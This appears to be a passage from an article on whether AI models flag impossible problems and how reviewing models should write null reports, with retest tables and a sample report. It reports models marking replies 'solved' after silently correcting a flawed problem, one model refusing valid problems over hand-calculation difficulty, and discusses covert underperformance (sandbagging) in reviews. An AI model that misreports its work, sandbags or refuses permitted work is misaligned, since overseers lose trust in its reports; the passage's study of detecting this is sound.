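A model that is good at solving problems may still fail to reject impossible ones. Claude Opus 4.8 solved more problems than GPT-5.5 but rejected a quarter as many impossible ones. gpt-oss-120b rejected ten impossible problems, but those rejections are not findings. It also rejected 14 valid problems, and each time it cited only the difficulty of calculating by hand. The other models rarely rejected a valid problem.

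Three recent models, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject an impossible problem in 12 of their 90 replies. In 11 of the 12, the model described the flaw, solved a corrected version and reported "solved". On the beam problem, for example, Fable 5.1 wrote that the gauge reading didn't fit the other information, ignored it and gave the correct solution for a beam that lifts. Models rather than people judged whether a reply described the flaw, but separate numerical checks confirmed that the answers fitted a corrected problem.

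In eight of the 11 corrections, the model ignored a gauge that contradicted everything else, as many engineers would. Anyone who read the whole reply would see what the model had done, but a program that read only the status would miss it. In five of the 11 replies, the correction appeared only in the prose, so even a program that read every structured field would have missed it.

The older models' failures are harder to excuse. On 14 of the 30 problems, Sonnet 5 ran a check that should have exposed the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Opus 4.8 stated the flaw in eight of its 23 misses, but in five of those eight it still gave figures for a state that cannot exist.

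Yang and Wang then retested four models with a status field that replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed", and asked the models for the type of defect and a reason. They also reran the original version for comparison.

| Model | Impossible problems rejected, old field | Rejected, new field | Valid problems solved, old field | Solved, new field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
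| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Gloaguen and colleagues' agents were much better at leaving already fixed code alone when the prompt said that this was acceptable. Here the models needed an acceptable way to report that something was wrong. The new field may also have prompted them to look harder, because Opus 4.8 had not even mentioned most of the flaws it missed at first. Three of the four models solved fewer valid problems with the new field, so a developer who changes the format should measure both how many flaws the models report and how many valid problems they solve.

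Opus 5 rejected 12 of the 30, but in three runs about a day earlier, with the same prompt and model name, it had rejected 23, 26 and 29. Yang and Wang cannot tell whether Anthropic had changed the model behind the name or whether its results vary more than those three runs showed. In either case, a recall figure can go out of date quickly. The rule of three has the same weakness, since it assumes that the next pass will resemble the previous ones.

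### Covert underperformance

A model may also report no findings because it did not try as hard as it could. Taylor and colleagues' auditors looked for models that hid an ability during a test, and a model could hold back in the same way during a review, by searching carelessly or leaving out what it found. An open refusal would be better, because the programmer would at least know that the review had not happened.

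The damage would depend on how far recall fell. If it fell from 60% to 40%, the chance of a flaw after a null report would rise from 4.5% to 6.6%, but the report would read the same. If the model held back only on certain kinds of work, a recall test on other material would not reveal the drop. To detect it, the developer would have to plant problems in that kind of work and make them hard to distinguish from real ones, so that the model could not recognise the test.

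### What a useful null report contains

Human auditors already describe how hard they looked. Trail of Bits' *cURL Security Assessment* (2022) gives the review's dates, the number of consultants and the effort (five and a half engineer-weeks, plus five days from colleagues). It defines the flaws the team looked for as those that could compromise the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, and has sections on what the team tested and how much that covered. The search was still incomplete, since other people reported three security problems during the audit that the team had not found (Stenberg, 2022, *The 2022 curl security audit*). But a reader can see how large the search was and decide how much to rely on it.

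A reviewing model's null report on a change to some payment software could do the same in a few sentences. The details here are invented:

> The review found no problems. It covered all 12 changed functions and the 31 functions that call them, but not the bank's own library, whose source code was unavailable. The model read each function twice, looking for arithmetic errors, unchecked input and missing permission checks, but not timing faults. It also ran the existing tests, which all passed. In a trial last week, the same model with the same instructions reported 31 of 50 faults of those three types planted in similar code.

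The list of functions matters because flaws in code the model never opened lower its recall just as much as flaws it overlooks. If the model had read only 70% of the change, and flaws were spread evenly, a recall of 60% on the code it read would be 42% for the whole change. The chance that the change has a flaw after a null report would then be 6.4%. The review software should take this list from a log, as with the number of tests in a data analysis.

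Naming the checks breaks "nothing is wrong" into several smaller claims, much as a radiologist reports on each organ separately. It also shows the programmer what she can do next, such as ask for the bank's library or have someone look for timing faults.

The planted faults provide the recall figure the formula needs. Finding 31 of 50 planted faults gives an estimated recall of 62%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 48% to 74%. With a 10% base rate and 5% false alarms, the chance of a flaw after the null report is between about 3% and 6%. That range is precise enough for most decisions if the planted faults resemble real ones. They often don't, because people tend to plant faults they know how to find, so the true recall is probably lower.

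A single average can also hide a type of fault that the model almost never catches, just as Xiong and Zhang's filter almost never caught weak hashing, so the trial should count each type separately. If the 31 successes included 16 of 17 arithmetic errors, 15 of 16 unchecked inputs and none of the 17 missing permission checks, the report should list missing permission checks as not covered, even though the model looked for them.
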